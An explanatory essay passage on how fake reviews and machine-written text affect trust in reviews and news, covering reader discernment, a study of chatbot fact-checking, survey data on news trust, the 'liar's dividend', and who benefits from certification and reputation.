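One view is that a little more doubt would be good for readers. In Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted?* (2026), the researcher Susan Mudambi sets out a moderate version, in which reviews still have some value but consumers, platforms and businesses all need to get better at judging them.

The model supports more caution by individual shoppers. When half the reviews are fake, a shopper who sees one positive review should put the chance that the product is good at 59%. A trusting shopper who still puts it at 75% will buy more poor products. In Akesson's experiment, a warning banner greatly reduced shoppers' losses. Honest sellers are worse off when shoppers become more careful, but the fake reviews are to blame.

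The case for scepticism is weaker for news, because most of the news that people see is true. Suppose a reader believes 70% of the true stories she meets and 40% of the false ones. Researchers call this 30-point gap her *discernment*. If constant warnings lower the figures to 50% and 20%, she becomes more sceptical, but her discernment doesn't change. Out of 100 stories, 95 of them true, she now rejects one more false story and 19 more true ones. If she had instead learned to recognise false stories, she might still believe 70% of the true ones but only 20% of the false ones.

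Labels like those in Altay and Gilardi's experiments mostly make readers doubt true and false stories alike. General warnings apparently do the same, since the participants whom Wang and colleagues told to expect false stories rejected many real ones. To get better at telling true stories from false ones, readers need good information about the particular story. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested a chatbot that correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. Its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by people did.

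The chatbot lowered belief in true headlines that it wrongly labeled false, and raised belief in false headlines that it rated as uncertain. Current models make fewer mistakes, so this result may not hold for them, but wrong verdicts will still mislead readers who can't check them.

### How far trust in news has fallen

Trust in news shows little sign so far of a general collapse. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, based on surveys in 48 countries and territories, found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time, the same as in each of the two previous years. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years by then. A stable average doesn't rule out harm from generated text, but a large and rapid loss of trust would have been visible.

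Many people are wary of chatbots as a source of news. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 9% of American adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes. Of those who got any news this way, only 24% found it easy to work out what was true, and about half at least sometimes came across news they thought was inaccurate. In a 2026 survey, about three-quarters of people who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a reason. These answers are about news from chatbots, so they don't show whether people have begun to doubt ordinary articles because a chatbot might have written them.

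### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for what a dishonest person gains when the public knows that fakes are common. A politician caught on a real recording can call it fake, and the excuse becomes more believable as fakes become more common.

The arithmetic used for reviews also shows how this could work with text. A voter thinks there is a 20% chance that the mayor takes bribes. A report of bribery would appear 60% of the time if he does and 3% of the time if he doesn't. Reading one raises her estimate to 83%. If she thinks somebody would fabricate a convincing report 30% of the time, whether or not he takes bribes, the same article raises it only to 36%. A corrupt mayor therefore benefits from fakes he had no part in making, and he benefits more if he can persuade voters that fakes are widespread.

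The best evidence on written reports comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which describes five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Falsely claiming that the story was misinformation won back some support, more than apologising or saying nothing did. This worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media in general.

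In surveys, politicians can gain support by dismissing true written reports as false, but there is little evidence that language models have increased this "liar's dividend". Politicians called true stories "fake news" long before ChatGPT, and people may already have been ready to doubt a written report because anyone can make one up. A direct test would compare support for a politician who says a reporter lied with support for one who says a chatbot wrote the story. The surveys also measured support immediately, whereas a real scandal would continue to produce documents, witnesses and reports from rival newspapers.

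Businesses can use the same excuse against reviews. A garage that overcharged a customer can reply to her one-star review by claiming that a competitor's bot wrote it. The excuse may work better against her than against a reporter. Several newspapers may report on a corrupt mayor, but the customer is a stranger to readers and has only her own account, and perhaps a receipt that most sites give her no way to show.

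### Who gains

Readers who stop trusting text rely more on what they already know about its source. In the model, a reader might start out 90% confident in a well-known brand, instead of 50%. One positive review raises that to 96% if all reviews are honest and to 93% if half are fake. That difference is three points, compared with 16 for the unknown product.

According to *Fake It Till You Make It*, chain restaurants benefit less from Yelp than independent ones do, and are less likely to commit review fraud. Rutgers University's *Not All “Review Bombing” Is Bad for Business* cites an estimate that an extra star on Yelp raises an independent restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. If diners stopped believing ratings, independents would lose a cheap way to show strangers that their food is good. Chains aren't always more honest, though. Watson and colleagues found that 10% of the businesses with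 alerts belonged to chains, compared with 7% of the others.

Reviewers with a recognised status gain too. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* found that diners' response to a restaurant's rating depends on how many reviews it has and whether Yelp has certified the reviewers as "elite", but not on how many Yelp friends the reviewers have. As readers rely more on such badges, fraudsters will have more reason to earn them, and honest customers without a badge will lose out whether or not the fraudsters succeed.

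Platforms and rating companies can earn money by vouching for others. *How to Fight Fakery and Build Consumer Trust* (Emory Business, 2023) points out that a review site's success depends on whether users trust it. Yelp's standing improved after an alert, which suggests that sites benefit from catching cheats publicly. For news, NewsGuard is launching a chatbot that answers only from sources it has rated as reliable, links to them prominently and shares revenue with them. Such a chatbot should avoid the fake local papers that ChatGPT has cited. It also makes NewsGuard's rating worth money to publishers and gives NewsGuard influence over which outlets readers see.

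Certification works only for readers who trust the certifier, and readers disagree about which outlets deserve trust. In a March 2025 Pew survey, 14% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the conservative outlet The Daily Wire as a source of news, compared with 3% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. New outlets face a harder problem because they have no reputation or rating. An honest new local newsroom can't prove that it is real by writing well, because a content farm can do that for a cent an article. It has to offer evidence that costs more to fake, such as reporters whom readers can meet at the town council.
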